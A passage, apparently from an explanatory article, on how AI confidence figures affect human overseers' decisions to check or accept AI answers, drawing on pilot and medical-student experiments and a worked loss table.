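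The threshold also depends on which mistakes matter most. If a point lost on the AI's errors is twice as bad as a point lost on its right answers, the DeepMind threshold rises from 74% to 85%. Evidence alone also takes longer to use, which matters more in a cockpit than in most text checking, because a pilot about to stall may have no time to work out a response from a diagnosis.

### When confidence information helps

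Confidence information helped the instructor pilots, but confidence percentages gave medical students little protection once the AI also explained its answer. One reason may be that the medical AI's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues point out that models can be wrong with high confidence, and that confidence helps people only if it matches how often the model is right.

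In the check-or-accept calculation, showing an AI's confidence in each answer can change which answers an overseer should check. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, a missed error counts as a loss of 100, a check counts as a loss of 15, and a check finds 90% of errors. An overseer who knows only the overall accuracy should check everything. If the AI reports 90% confidence on half of its answers and 50% on the rest, an overseer who believes these figures should accept the first half and check the second.

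| What the overseer sees | How often the AI is really right | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only the overall figure, 70% | 70% | 18 |
| Confidence of 90% or 50% | 90% or 50%, as stated | 15 |
| Confidence of 90% or 50% | 70% in both halves | 24 |

Accurate confidence figures save the overseer effort where checking isn't worthwhile. Uninformative figures are worse than none, because they lead the overseer to stop checking answers that are no more likely to be right than the others. To find out which kind an AI produces, an employer could give it questions with known solutions, group its answers by stated confidence, and count how many in each group are right.

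Even accurate confidence figures help only someone who can act on the doubt they raise. An overseer can use them to decide when to look for another answer, but not to decide where to look or what the right answer is. The pilots had two main responses to choose from and could feel whether the first was working. A medical student who learns that the AI's confidence in a drug is only 55% still has to work out which of the other four might be better.

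Another difference is that the icing aid gave no argument for its information, so users had nothing to weigh against a low confidence reading. The medical students saw a percentage that gave them reason for caution alongside a fluent argument that the answer was right, and the argument seems to have had more influence.

These results suggest a display that none of the experiments tested. An AI with well-tested confidence figures could show its verdict and reasons when it is likely to be right, and only its evidence otherwise. DeepMind's results would put the threshold at about 74% confidence, or higher where errors are especially harmful. Overseers would soon learn that a missing verdict means the AI's confidence is low, which would give them a reason to read the evidence closely.
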